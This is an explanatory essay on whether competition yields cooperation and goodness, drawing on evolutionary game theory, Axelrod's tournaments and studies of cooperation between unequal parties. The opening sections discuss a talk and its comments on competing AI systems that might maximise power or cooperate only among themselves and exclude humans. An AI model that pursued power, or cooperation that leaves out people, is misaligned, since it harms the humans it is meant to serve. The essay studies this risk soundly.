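# Does competition produce cooperation and goodness? The evidence from evolution, human history and the treatment of animals

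## The claim, the objection and the ideas needed to judge them

Evolutionary biologists have long asked how competition for survival could produce animals that help one another, and philosophers have asked whether such help has much to do with morality. Both questions have come up again in discussions of artificial intelligence, because some writers expect a future in which many AI systems compete for resources and the chance to copy themselves. People might live tolerably alongside those systems if competition tends to make its winners kind. But if human kindness grew out of circumstances that AI systems will not share, the human case gives much less reason to expect kindness from them.

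On 3 December 2025, Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, defended a fairly hopeful view at a San Diego workshop on the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all economically important work). *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* listed his talk as "When does competition lead to recognisable values?", and a transcript appeared online in January 2026.

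Millidge was answering a fear that the essayist Scott Alexander described in "Meditations on Moloch". AI systems can copy themselves very fast, so they may soon become so numerous that resources limit their growth, which economists call Malthusian competition. Any value that does not help a system gain resources or reproduce is then a handicap. Systems without that value displace those that have it, until the only systems left are those that maximise power and reproduction.

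Millidge replied that living things have always been under Malthusian competition. Plankton drift in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest, because any species that becomes very common creates an opening for others that happen to counter it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The example shows only that variety can survive hard competition, and Millidge granted that plankton presumably have no values. The argument rests mainly on humans, who also came out of Malthusian competition and have love and friendship. On this account, people who form a group overpower people who fight alone, so competition favoured the drives that hold groups together: affection between allies, anger at cheats, and even envy, which makes people resist anyone who gathers too much power. Societies then turned these drives into ideals they could teach,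 such as charity and justice. Other mammals seem to have similar drives, and Millidge thought that a society of competing AIs might arrive at similar values.

A commenter on the transcript objected that no natural force systematically produces goodness, including competition and slack (freedom from competitive pressure). The commenter linked this outlook to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote of a "fundamental mistrust towards Nature" in *Deep atheism and AI risk*. Carlsmith's July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, was about how good values might be at an inherent disadvantage. Millidge mostly agreed with the objection, but replied that competition can produce goodness in some circumstances, and did so in human evolution. Millidge added that even if many paths lead to cooperation among AIs, that cooperation need not involve humans. In a further comment, a reader asked whether competition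 had produced cooperation and goodness only among humans "of similar power", and considered what humans have done to the other beings on the planet a better guide to AI risk.

Both sides accept that competition sometimes leads to kindness, but they disagree about how special the circumstances were when it did.

A similar debate took place in the nineteenth century. In the 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics", the English biologist T. H. Huxley argued that ethical progress depends on combating "the cosmic process", which included the struggle for existence, rather than imitating it. John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also titled *Evolution and Ethics*, pointed to expressions in the lecture that softened this opposition between ethics and the cosmic process. In *Mutual Aid* (1902), the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin described journeys through Siberia and northern Manchuria, where animals struggled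 hard against the climate. Kropotkin looked eagerly for a bitter struggle between members of the same species but failed to find it. According to Ruth Kinna's *Kropotkin and Huxley*, the essays behind the book began in September 1890, so they did not start as a reply to Huxley's lecture. They also give less support than one might expect to the modern claim that competition produces cooperation, since they describe animals helping one another where competition among them was weak.

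### Cooperation, altruism and goodness

Natural selection requires three conditions: organisms vary, they pass some of that variation to their offspring, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The variants that leave more offspring become more common over generations. Competition between companies or AI systems can work the same way, with copies or influence in place of offspring.

Selection among individuals does not necessarily favour what is good for the group, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* notes. Many ecologists in the mid-twentieth century assumed that selection would favour whatever was good for the species. The entry gives the example of vervet monkeys, which make alarm calls when they see a predator. A call protects the others but draws attention to the caller. A monkey that stays silent still hears the others' warnings and runs less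 risk, so other things being equal silence should spread, even though a troop of silent monkeys is worse off than a troop of callers. The silent monkey is a defector, meaning that it benefits from others' cooperation without sharing the risk.

West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition rules out accidental benefits. Elephants produce dung to get rid of waste, so they are not cooperating with the beetles that eat it. Two species of bacteria that live on each other's waste are not cooperating either, though both gain. They would be if one species evolved to release more waste because the extra food made its partner release more in return. For people, and for any AI system that chooses its actions, the matching question is whether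 they acted partly because the other party would benefit.

Altruism is cooperation that leaves the one who acts worse off overall. West and colleagues measure this over a whole lifetime, so a favour does not count as altruistic if a neighbour later returns a larger one. The biological definition does not depend on motive. Sterile worker ants are among the most extreme altruists because they leave no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen produce hers, though they presumably intend nothing by it.

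Goodness in a person, in the ordinary sense, involves motive. A good person cares about others for their own sake, including those who can neither repay a kindness nor retaliate for an injury. An honest merchant who would rob a helpless customer if nobody could ever find out is cooperative but not good. Dealings between equals are therefore a poor test of goodness, because self-interested people would behave in much the same way as good people. The difference shows in how people treat those who can neither help nor harm them.

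### Two games

Game theorists have a compact model of the monkeys' problem. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In the version that Nowak (2006) uses in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators then earn *b* − *c* each, and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator ends with −*c* and the defector with *b*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the row player's payoffs are these:

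| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 instead of 2, and if the other player defects, it earns 0 instead of −1. Either way, defecting earns 1 more, which is the amount a player gives up by cooperating. If both players reason this way, they each end with 0 when they could have had 2.

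The same arithmetic applies to creatures that never reason. Suppose a fraction *x* of a large population cooperates, pairs form at random, and payoffs are measured in offspring. A cooperator averages 3*x* − 1 and a defector 3*x*, so competition favours defectors at every value of *x* and they gradually take over. As they do, the population's average payoff, 2*x*, falls from 2 towards 0, and both types have fewer offspring.

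The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each player may pay into a fund, which the organiser doubles and shares equally among all players. In a group of four, a player who pays in 1 gets back only 0.5 from that contribution, although the group gains overall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that in many experiments players contributed at first and then stopped as free-riding spread, but contributions held steady when players could punish free-riders or had a reputation to protect.

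### The three steps of the optimistic argument

Millidge argues that competition produces cooperation, that cooperation produces goodness, and that the human result carries over to AI. The existence of kind people shows that the first two steps can happen, but a forecast about AI depends on the steps happening reliably.

Competition reliably produces cooperation only if it does so from most starting points and under most conditions that competitors are likely to meet. The prisoner's dilemma shows that selection alone, in a population that mixes at random, works against cooperation. Cooperation also needs something like repeated meetings or a tendency for cooperators to find one another, and mathematical models can be used to calculate how much of it is enough. Competition produced tapeworms as well as humans, and humans are a biased sample because any species able to discuss the origins of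 kindness is bound to be one of the more cooperative ones. The mechanism described in the talk, a group overpowering people who stand alone, also requires a loser, and cooperation within the group is little evidence of how its members treat outsiders.

For the second step to hold, creatures that evolved to cooperate would have to come to care about their partners for the partners' own sake, and keep caring when a partner has nothing left to give. People disagree about whether calculated cooperation has any moral worth. One commenter on Millidge's transcript warned that corporations usefully have identities and reputations and can make agreements, but said they didn't care about any corporation for its own sake and thought a world of only corporations would be dead. Another doubted that human drives are the only way to solve the problem that those drives solved. In this commenter's view, evolution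 could have produced tool-using social omnivores with instincts very unlike ours, which might have cooperated well enough in ways that humans would not recognise as good.

The last step has two requirements. Whatever made humans good would have to be present among AI systems, and humans would have to be among those who benefit. A society of machines could meet the first requirement without meeting the second. The commenter who wrote about corporations could imagine machines with trust, coalitions and something like affection, but saw no good reason to be confident that any of it would extend to people. Millidge also argued that human goodness would carry over to AI because language models learn from human writing and so already understand human ideals. This is a serious argument, but it relies on what AI systems inherit from humans and would hold just as well if those systems never competed.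 Understanding an ideal is also different from living by it.

The argument also becomes less certain with each step. If each step had a four-in-five chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole argument would have about a one-in-two chance of holding. If a step failed, developers might still make AI systems good by other means, but we could not rely on competition to do it.

### Six conditions for cooperative values

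Millidge did not claim that cooperative values evolve everywhere, and named six conditions under which they do.

- Roughly equal power. When no agent can defeat all the rest together, coalitions can restrain a bully. A single dominant system, which writers on AI call a singleton, has nothing to check it.
- Positive-sum dealings, in which both sides can come out ahead. Two agents with exactly opposed goals have nothing to trade.
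- Policing of defection and deception. Many human values exist to do this job, so a world where cheating was impossible might have less use for them.
- Memory and reputation. In a single prisoner's dilemma it pays to defect, whereas players who will meet again can reward and punish. (The talk recommended a forgiving form of "tit-for-tat", a strategy of copying the other player's last move, but described it as opening without cooperation. The version that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments opens by cooperating.)
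- Communication good enough for agents to negotiate.
- Limited computation. On this view a rule like "thou shalt not steal" is a shortcut for agents who cannot work out, case by case, when stealing would pay. An agent that could work it out would have no need of the rule.

Some of these look easier for AI systems than for people. In the talk, Millidge suggested that AIs might share their internal states directly, remember every past dealing, and inspect one another's workings for signs of deceit. Others look harder. Very capable systems might calculate the best moment to defect instead of following rules. Systems that can merge or copy themselves do not fit a theory about separate agents bargaining, and a system with one fixed goal has less to trade than a person who wants many things. Gaps in power might also grow very wide, although Millidge noted that being stronger than anyone else is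 far from being stronger than everyone else combined.

That last remark is reassuring mainly for parties strong enough to matter in a coalition. The six conditions describe when agents will cooperate with each other, and humans might not meet them even if every AI system did. Millidge saw this problem, and the talk's proposals included aligning as many AI systems as possible so that they would band together against the dangerous ones. Another proposal was to connect human brains directly to AI systems, because people who can only talk are too slow to take part and would be left "sitting on the sidelines".

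## Mathematical models of when selection favours cooperation

In a population that mixes at random, selection favours defectors in the one-off prisoner's dilemma, however large the benefit of cooperation. Cooperators do slightly worse in a small population than in a large one, because a cooperator cannot receive its own help. Suppose five of 11 individuals cooperate, with a benefit *b* of 3 and a cost *c* of 1. Each cooperator has four helpers among the other ten and averages 3 × 4/10 − 1 = 0.2. Each defector has five and averages 3 × 5/10 = 1.5.

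Cooperation can therefore spread only if some added mechanism directs help towards cooperators. Nowak described five such mechanisms and derived a condition for each. The same conditions can apply to culture because strategies can also spread by imitation, as Taylor and Nowak (2007) note in *Transforming the Dilemma*.

### Nowak's five rules

| Mechanism | Condition | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
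| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | Relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | Chance of meeting again above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | Chance of knowing a reputation above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | Fewer than 3 neighbours each |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | Maximum group size less than twice the number of groups |

Kin selection depends on shared genes. A gene that leads its carrier to help a sibling has an even chance of being in the sibling too, so some of the benefit reaches copies of the same gene. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability of sharing a gene through kinship: 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. In a simple version of the model, each individual meets its own type in a fraction *r* of its encounters and a random individual in the rest. Cooperators then do better than defectors by *rb* − *c*, however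 rare or common they are. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperators are ahead by 0.5 (3/2 − 1) for siblings but behind by about 0.6 (3/8 − 1) for cousins. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, point out that anything that makes like meet like more often than chance would have the same effect, even without shared genes.

In direct reciprocity, the same two players meet again after each round with probability *w*, so they play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Nowak compares players who always defect with tit-for-tat players, who cooperate first and then copy their partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn *b* − *c* in every round, while a defector who meets one of them earns *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a tit-for-tat player paired with another earns an average total of 20 if *w* is 0.9, compared with 3 for the defector,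 and the two totals are equal if *w* is 1/3.

This condition only ensures that tit-for-tat can persist once it is common. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and never recovers the loss, while the defectors get 0 from one another. Defection is thus also evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few players who try something else do worse than the majority. At *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat has to make up about 6% of the population before it does better than defection, and at *w* = 0.5 it has to make up half. A little kinship can let tit-for-tat spread even when it is rare. In the model that Ale and colleagues use, *w* is the chance that a player knows what sort of partner it faces. If that chance is 0.9, tit-for-tat can spread from a tiny minority once *r* is above about 0.05, whereas kin selection alone would need an *r* above 0.33.

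In indirect reciprocity, a third party returns the favour. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. If they recognise a defector with probability *q*, it receives an average of *b*(1 − *q*) from each cooperator. At *q* = 1/2 this is 1.5, less than the 2 that cooperators earn from one another, though defection remains stable here too. The payoffs match those of direct reciprocity apart from a scaling factor, so Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, count only four distinct mechanisms among the five rules.

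The reputation model also assumes that everyone is either good or bad, and that everyone who knows a person's reputation agrees on it. Nowak noted that nobody had exactly analysed the case where people hold different private opinions of the same person. The outcome also depends on how people earn a good reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that one simple norm emerged robustly in their model. Under this norm, people gain a good reputation by helping the good or refusing to help the bad, and they lose it by refusing to help the good or by helping the bad, even out of pity.

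Network reciprocity needs no memory or reputation. Individuals occupy the points of a network, and each cooperator incurs a cost *c* for each of its *k* neighbours to receive a benefit *b*. When an individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the gap, and those that have done well are more likely to succeed. Cooperators can survive by forming clusters in which they mostly help one another. Selection favours cooperation only if *b* is greater than *kc*, the cost of helping all *k* neighbours. Nowak's derivation covers networks in which each individual has at least three neighbours, so a benefit of three times the cost is just too small even in the most favourable case. On a square grid, where each individual has four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole,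 Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) reports that experiments with people seem to support the rule but not its assumption that people imitate neighbours who do better.

In the model behind Nowak's rule for group selection, individuals help or exploit members of their own group, and a group that reaches its maximum size *n* may split in two. When it does, a group picked at random dies out, which keeps the number of groups at *m*. Selection among individuals favours defectors, who outbreed cooperators inside any mixed group, but selection among groups favours cooperators, whose groups grow and split faster. With ten groups of at most 15, the rule requires the benefit to be more than 2.5 times the cost. The rule assumes many groups, and the fuller version, 1 + *n*/(*m* − 2), raises the requirement to about 2.9, so a ratio of 3 is still enough. Migration raises the required ratio further, by the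 average number of migrants that a group accepts over its lifetime. Two migrants per group would therefore defeat cooperation at a ratio of 3, however many groups there were.

All five conditions can be written as a requirement that some fraction exceed *c*/*b*, which is one third in these examples. The fraction is 1/*k* for networks and *m*/(*m* + *n*) for groups. Each mechanism directs enough help towards those who also help, but Taylor and Nowak warn against concluding from such similarities that kin selection and group selection are the same process. Once the kin, network or group condition holds, cooperators do better at any frequency and can spread from very few. Under either kind of reciprocity, a population of defectors can persist indefinitely even when the condition holds.

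These thresholds are rough guides. Nowak assumes that *b* and *c* are the same for everyone, that there are only two strategies, and that nobody makes mistakes. The network and group rules also assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, and the group rule assumes that groups rarely split. Taylor and Nowak relaxed one restriction by allowing any payoffs that make a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators and defectors could then coexist stably under kin, network or group selection, which cannot happen in the simpler game.

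### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of the popular confidence in reciprocity comes from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Each player scored 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and the victim 0. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It won again in a field of 63, where the entrants did not know how long a match would last.

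Tit-for-tat never finishes a match ahead of its opponent, since it defects only in reply to a defection. It won because it scored well with many different partners. Axelrod said it did so because it was nice (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving, simple and free of envy.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate version of tit-for-tat that could end cycles of retaliation, won 31%. The programs cooperated unusually often, 75% of the time on average. Entrants already knew the result of the first tournament, and many had written programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it.

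Small changes to the conditions removed its lead. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being reversed, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. In a larger field of 272 strategies without such errors, none of the original entries finished higher than sixteenth. Most of the leaders were programs that researchers had trained with evolutionary or similar algorithms. These cooperated readily with one another but appeared to gain some points by exploiting weaker programs.

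No program could have been best against every opponent. Against one that always defects, the best first move is to defect, because cooperating loses a point and gains nothing. Against one that cooperates until the other player defects and always defects after that, the best first move in a long match is to cooperate. A program has to make its first move before it has seen the opponent play, so it cannot be sure of choosing the right one in both cases.

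Tit-for-tat copes badly with errors. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the feud continues until another accident ends it. A strategy called generous tit-for-tat avoids this by cooperating after a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two times in three when *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. Another strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Nowak considers tit-for-tat good at starting cooperation among defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift better at maintaining it.

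But forgiveness can also let defectors return. Once nearly everyone cooperates, players who cooperate unconditionally do at least as well as those who would retaliate, so unconditional cooperators can become common. Defectors can then exploit them and spread. Nowak reports that populations in models with errors often cycle between defectors, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperators, so cooperation may not last.

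### Bad equilibria, punishment and extortion

Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem, and Taylor and Nowak cite a 1986 version by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Roughly, if players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium.

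Suppose that Ann cooperates in every round and Bob only in every second round, and that each will defect forever if the other breaks the pattern. If cooperating takes 1 point from the cooperator and gives the other player 3, Ann averages 0.5 points a round and Bob 2.5. The arrangement is unfair to Ann, but she would get nothing after a breakdown. If the chance of another round is at least about 77%, neither player can gain by breaking the pattern. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem does not predict which of these a population will reach, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is weak evidence that competition will lead to it.

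Punishment can deter defection, but it can also sustain outcomes that are bad for everyone. For example, a group of ten might have a rule that each member must destroy one unit of food a week. If someone refuses, each of the other nine fines them 0.5 units, losing 0.1 units to do so, and treats anyone who fails to impose the fine as another rule-breaker. A member loses 1 unit by obeying and 4.5 by refusing, so everyone obeys, and members rarely lose food by imposing fines. They would all be better off without the rule, but nobody gains by being the first to break it.

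The same calculation would apply to a rule to share food or a rule against helping strangers. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Punishment makes a norm stable because it leaves people worse off for breaking the norm, whether or not the norm benefits anyone. We therefore learn little about whether a norm is kind from seeing that people reliably follow it under threat of punishment.

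Punishment is also hard to explain. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that people who punish defectors provide a public good, so those who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can take advantage of them. Nowak does not count punishment as a sixth mechanism because every evolutionary model of it that existed in 2006 relied on reputation, groups or networks to establish cooperation, which punishment then increased.

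Extortion poses a different problem, since it works through a partner's own attempts to do well. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. Using the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, they give an example in which the extortioner's gain above the mutual-defection score of 1 is always three times the partner's gain. The extortioner only has to remember the last round:

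- If both cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13.
- If only the extortioner cooperated, cooperate with probability 1/2.
- If only the partner cooperated, cooperate with probability 7/26.
- If both defected, defect.

The partner can raise their own score only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's score three times as fast. If the partner always cooperates, they get about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner gets 3.73. Steady mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3. Press and Dyson also simulated partners who adjusted their strategy in small steps to improve their own score, against an extortioner who demanded a fivefold share. In every run the partner ended up giving the extortioner the maximum. Remembering more of the earlier rounds would not have helped the partner.

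Adapting to one's own advantage, as selection does, is the wrong response to an extortioner. A partner who understands what is happening can instead refuse to cooperate in the hope of a fairer offer, though refusing leaves both worse off. This works only if the extortioner is still attentive and willing to change. Two players who both know about such strategies have reason to negotiate a fair split.

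Stewart and Plotkin (2013) gave the main reply in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Extortion works against a partner who gives in, but in an evolving population a successful strategy soon meets copies of itself. Two extortionate strategies end up defecting against each other, and each gets only the score for mutual defection. Generous strategies do well together because they cooperate fully. When an opponent defects, a generous strategy scores lower than the opponent, but the opponent loses something too.

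The successful generous strategies are only moderately generous. Suppose an opponent's defections push the generous player's score 1 point below the payoff for mutual cooperation. For strategies of the kind that Press and Dyson discovered, Stewart and Plotkin showed that the opponent's score must then fall at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) points below that payoff to prevent any rival from having a selective advantage in a population of *N*. This minimum is about 0.51 points in a population of 100 and a full point in a population of two. No generous strategy can impose a full-point loss, because a generous player loses more than its opponent, and in a population of two the higher scorer has the selective advantage.

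Simulations agreed with the algebra. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players who all began as extortioners, again with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and on average the populations evolved to be generous. In a second set of runs, players could adopt any strategy that depends only on the previous round. All but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as would be expected by chance.

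This supports the optimistic view, because nobody built the generosity in and the extortioners had a head start. But extortion flourished in very small populations, and someone dealing with a single extortioner gets no help from what would happen in a large population. Stewart and Plotkin's later work was also less encouraging. *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014) reports that selfish strategies could be more successful in a more flexible version of the game.

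### Who the models leave out

Each of the five mechanisms directs help to particular recipients: relatives, partners one will meet again, people in good standing, neighbours or members of one's own group. None favours helping anyone else. Nowak points out that direct reciprocity requires each party to be able to help the other, and to lose less by helping than the other gains. In the group model, cooperators help only their own group, and their groups can multiply only as other groups die out. The generous strategies are likewise generous only to other players in the same game.

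The models also include only the players' payoffs. Press and Dyson mention cartel pricing among the behaviours that researchers have long studied with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two companies cooperate by keeping their prices high, and either defects by cutting its price. The cartel is a success by every measure in this section, and it is likely to last longer the more forgiving the companies are. Customers pay the higher prices, but they have no moves or payoffs in the game. A larger model could include them as players, and their outcomes would then depend on how they could help or harm the companies.

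## Models of cooperation between unequal parties

Withdrawing help punishes a partner only if the partner valued the help. Tit-for-tat therefore gives little protection to a player whose help the other barely values. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues calculated how unequal players can become before reciprocity fails (*Social dilemmas among unequals*, 2019).

### How much inequality reciprocity can bear

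Hauser and colleagues studied a repeated public goods game in which players can differ in endowment and productivity. A player's endowment works like a regular income and limits how much the player can contribute in each round. A player's productivity is the number by which the organiser multiplies that player's contributions before sharing out the pool equally. After each round, another follows with probability δ.

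Full cooperation means that all players pay in everything, every time. Hauser and colleagues proved that this is possible in equilibrium only if it is possible among players who use a strategy called Grim. A Grim player contributes until somebody holds back, and then never contributes again. If that threat does not deter a player, nothing else in the game will. Writing *e* for a player's endowment and *r* for their productivity, Grim deters player *i* in a group of *n* if

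(δ/*n*) × Σ *rⱼeⱼ* ≥ (1 − *rᵢ*/*n*) × *eᵢ*

where the sum covers all the other players. The left side is the value to player *i* of the others' contributions in the next round, multiplied by the chance that there is a next round. The right side is what player *i* saves by keeping the endowment now.

Suppose two players each have a productivity of 1.6. Each unit contributed to the pool becomes 1.6 units, split equally, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8. If δ is 0.9, the players can expect ten rounds, counting the present one. A player with 75 units a round who stops contributing saves 15 in each of the ten rounds, or 150 in all. If the partner, who has 25 units a round, responds by stopping too, the richer player loses 20 in each of the nine later rounds, or 180, and so does better to keep contributing. With endowments of 80 and 20, the richer player would save 160 and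 lose only 144, and so does better to stop.

In general, for cooperation to last, the richer player's endowment can be at most 4δ times the poorer player's, or 3.6 times when δ is 0.9. The poorer player is not tempted to stop cooperating, because with 25 units against the richer player's 75, stopping would save 5 units a round but lose 60.

A longer relationship helps only a little, since the limit stays below 4 however likely the game is to continue. The productivity of cooperation matters more. At the same δ of 0.9, the limit is about 17 if both productivities are 1.9, but only 1.35 if both are 1.2. Mistakes make the limit stricter. A single accidental defection ends cooperation between Grim players for good. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from errors, but at a productivity of 1.6 it can sustain full cooperation only up to a ratio of about 1.9.

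Hauser and colleagues also proved that in every game of this kind, full cooperation becomes impossible once one player holds too large a share of the total, though smaller bargains can survive. If one player has 1,000 units a round and the other has 10, the same arithmetic allows the poorer player to contribute all 10 in return for anything from about 3 to 36. Reciprocity can therefore exist without equal power, but the weaker party needs something to offer, and the most it can get in return is proportional to that offer.

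### When inequality helps

Some inequality makes cooperation easier if the more productive player is also the richer one. Suppose one player has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3. The first loses 0.05 on each unit they contribute and the second loses 0.35, so the second is more tempted to stop. With equal endowments, full cooperation needs at least a 37% chance of another round. If the more productive player has about 2.2 times as much as the other, a 17% chance is enough, because the less productive player has less to withhold and would lose the other's larger contributions if cooperation ended.

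This can go as far as giving one player no endowment. In one example, three players have productivities of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1. With a 30% chance of another round, full cooperation is impossible if they have equal endowments, but possible if the first has 80% of the total, the second has 20% and the third has none. The third player still receives a third of the pool, because the organiser divides it equally and the other two cannot exclude anyone. Reciprocity does not explain this share, since the third player has nothing to withhold.

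Hauser and colleagues then tested the theory by pairing 436 people online for at least 20 rounds. In the table, the surplus is the pair's total payoff minus its total endowment.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Share of endowment contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
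| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Cooperation was weakest when the richer player was less productive. In that treatment, full cooperation could not be an equilibrium at any δ, because the richer player would save about 26 units a round by no longer contributing and lose only about 24. The richer players contributed 40% of their endowments and the poorer players 63%. The poorer players matched or exceeded the percentage their partner had contributed in the previous round 86% of the time, and the richer players did so 45% of the time.

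The poorer players still did well, averaging 43.5 units a round from an endowment of 25, while the richer players averaged 79.5 from an endowment of 75. The three-to-one gap weakened cooperation, but it did not lead the richer players to exploit the poorer ones. This is only modest evidence about larger gaps, since the rules guaranteed an equal division of the pool and the participants presumably brought ordinary human ideas of fairness.

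### Isolating bullies

In these games a mistreated player can stop contributing but cannot find a better partner. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the Bullies*, simulated agents who can. In each round, every agent visits another, and both choose whether to be aggressive or to defer. If one is aggressive and the other defers, the aggressive agent gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both defer, each gets 0.6. If both are aggressive, they fight, and the higher-ranked agent always wins. The winner gets a prize *f*, which Foley and colleagues varied between 0 and 1, and the loser gets 0.

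When *f* is low, the agents settle on a convention, such as hosts deferring to visitors, which avoids fights and treats everyone alike. Once *f* reaches 0.4, the top-ranked agent does at least as well by fighting an aggressive opponent as by deferring, so it has no reason to follow the convention. Among 20 agents that met at random, more became bullies as *f* rose, and the convention collapsed at about 0.7. Above that level, agents in the top half of the ranking were always aggressive and those in the bottom half always deferred.

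Agents who could choose whom to visit learned to return to hosts who had treated them well. Hardly anyone visited the bullies, though they continued to visit others. Most agents kept to the convention even at the highest values of *f*, and no more than about a fifth became bullies.

In the last version of the model, agents also rose or fell in rank according to their accumulated payoffs. Bullies lost visitors, then income and eventually rank, until they learned to defer as hosts. They then attracted visitors, rose through the ranks and became bullies again. Every agent spent a similar amount of time at each rank, so long-run inequality disappeared.

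This is good news for weak parties, because the agents contained the bullies without communicating or planning together. But both partner choice and shifting ranks were necessary. Without partner choice nobody could isolate a bully, and with fixed ranks an isolated bully kept its power. How quickly agents learned whom to visit also mattered. At a hundredth of the usual rate, with *f* at 0.4, a quarter of the simulations had cycles longer than the full million rounds.

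The result also depends on bullies doing little harm. Agents could not refuse a visit, but a host who deferred to an aggressive visitor still gained 0.4, and no outcome was worse than 0. Agents at the bottom could rise in rank by accumulating these small gains. When Foley and colleagues subtracted an amount from the payoffs of every meeting before calculating ranks, the regular cycles disappeared and ranks changed more or less at random, although hosts still generally deferred to visitors.

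Bullies in the model also earn income only by meeting others and cannot stop anyone from avoiding them, whereas slave-owners keep their power by preventing people from leaving. Isolation would do little harm to an agent that could produce everything it needed by itself.

### How partners divide the gains

In the earlier example, the poorer player could receive anything from 3 to 36 units in return for 10, and the condition for cooperation does not determine how much. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that in a mutualism, a relationship from which two species both benefit, the species that evolves more slowly tends to get a disproportionate share. This reverses the Red Queen effect, familiar from arms races between predators and prey, in which the party that adapts faster has the advantage.

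O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, explains this by analogy with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to.

Evolution can produce the same result without any planning. Suppose that members of two species each make a large or a modest demand of a partner from the other species. If both demands are modest, each side gets 1.5. If only one is large, the side making it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both are large, neither side gets anything. When half of each species starts with large demands, a modest demand earns 1.25 on average and a large one earns 1, so both species start to shift towards modest demands. The species that evolves faster is the first to have fewer than a third of its members making large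 demands. Members of the slower species then do better by making large demands, while the faster species keeps shifting towards modest ones.

A similar effect can arise between human groups that differ only in size. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, called it the cultural Red King effect. If a population of 20 includes a minority of two and people meet at random, about 95% of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while about 11% of a majority member's encounters are with the minority. The minority therefore learns to accommodate the majority long before the majority learns much about the minority.

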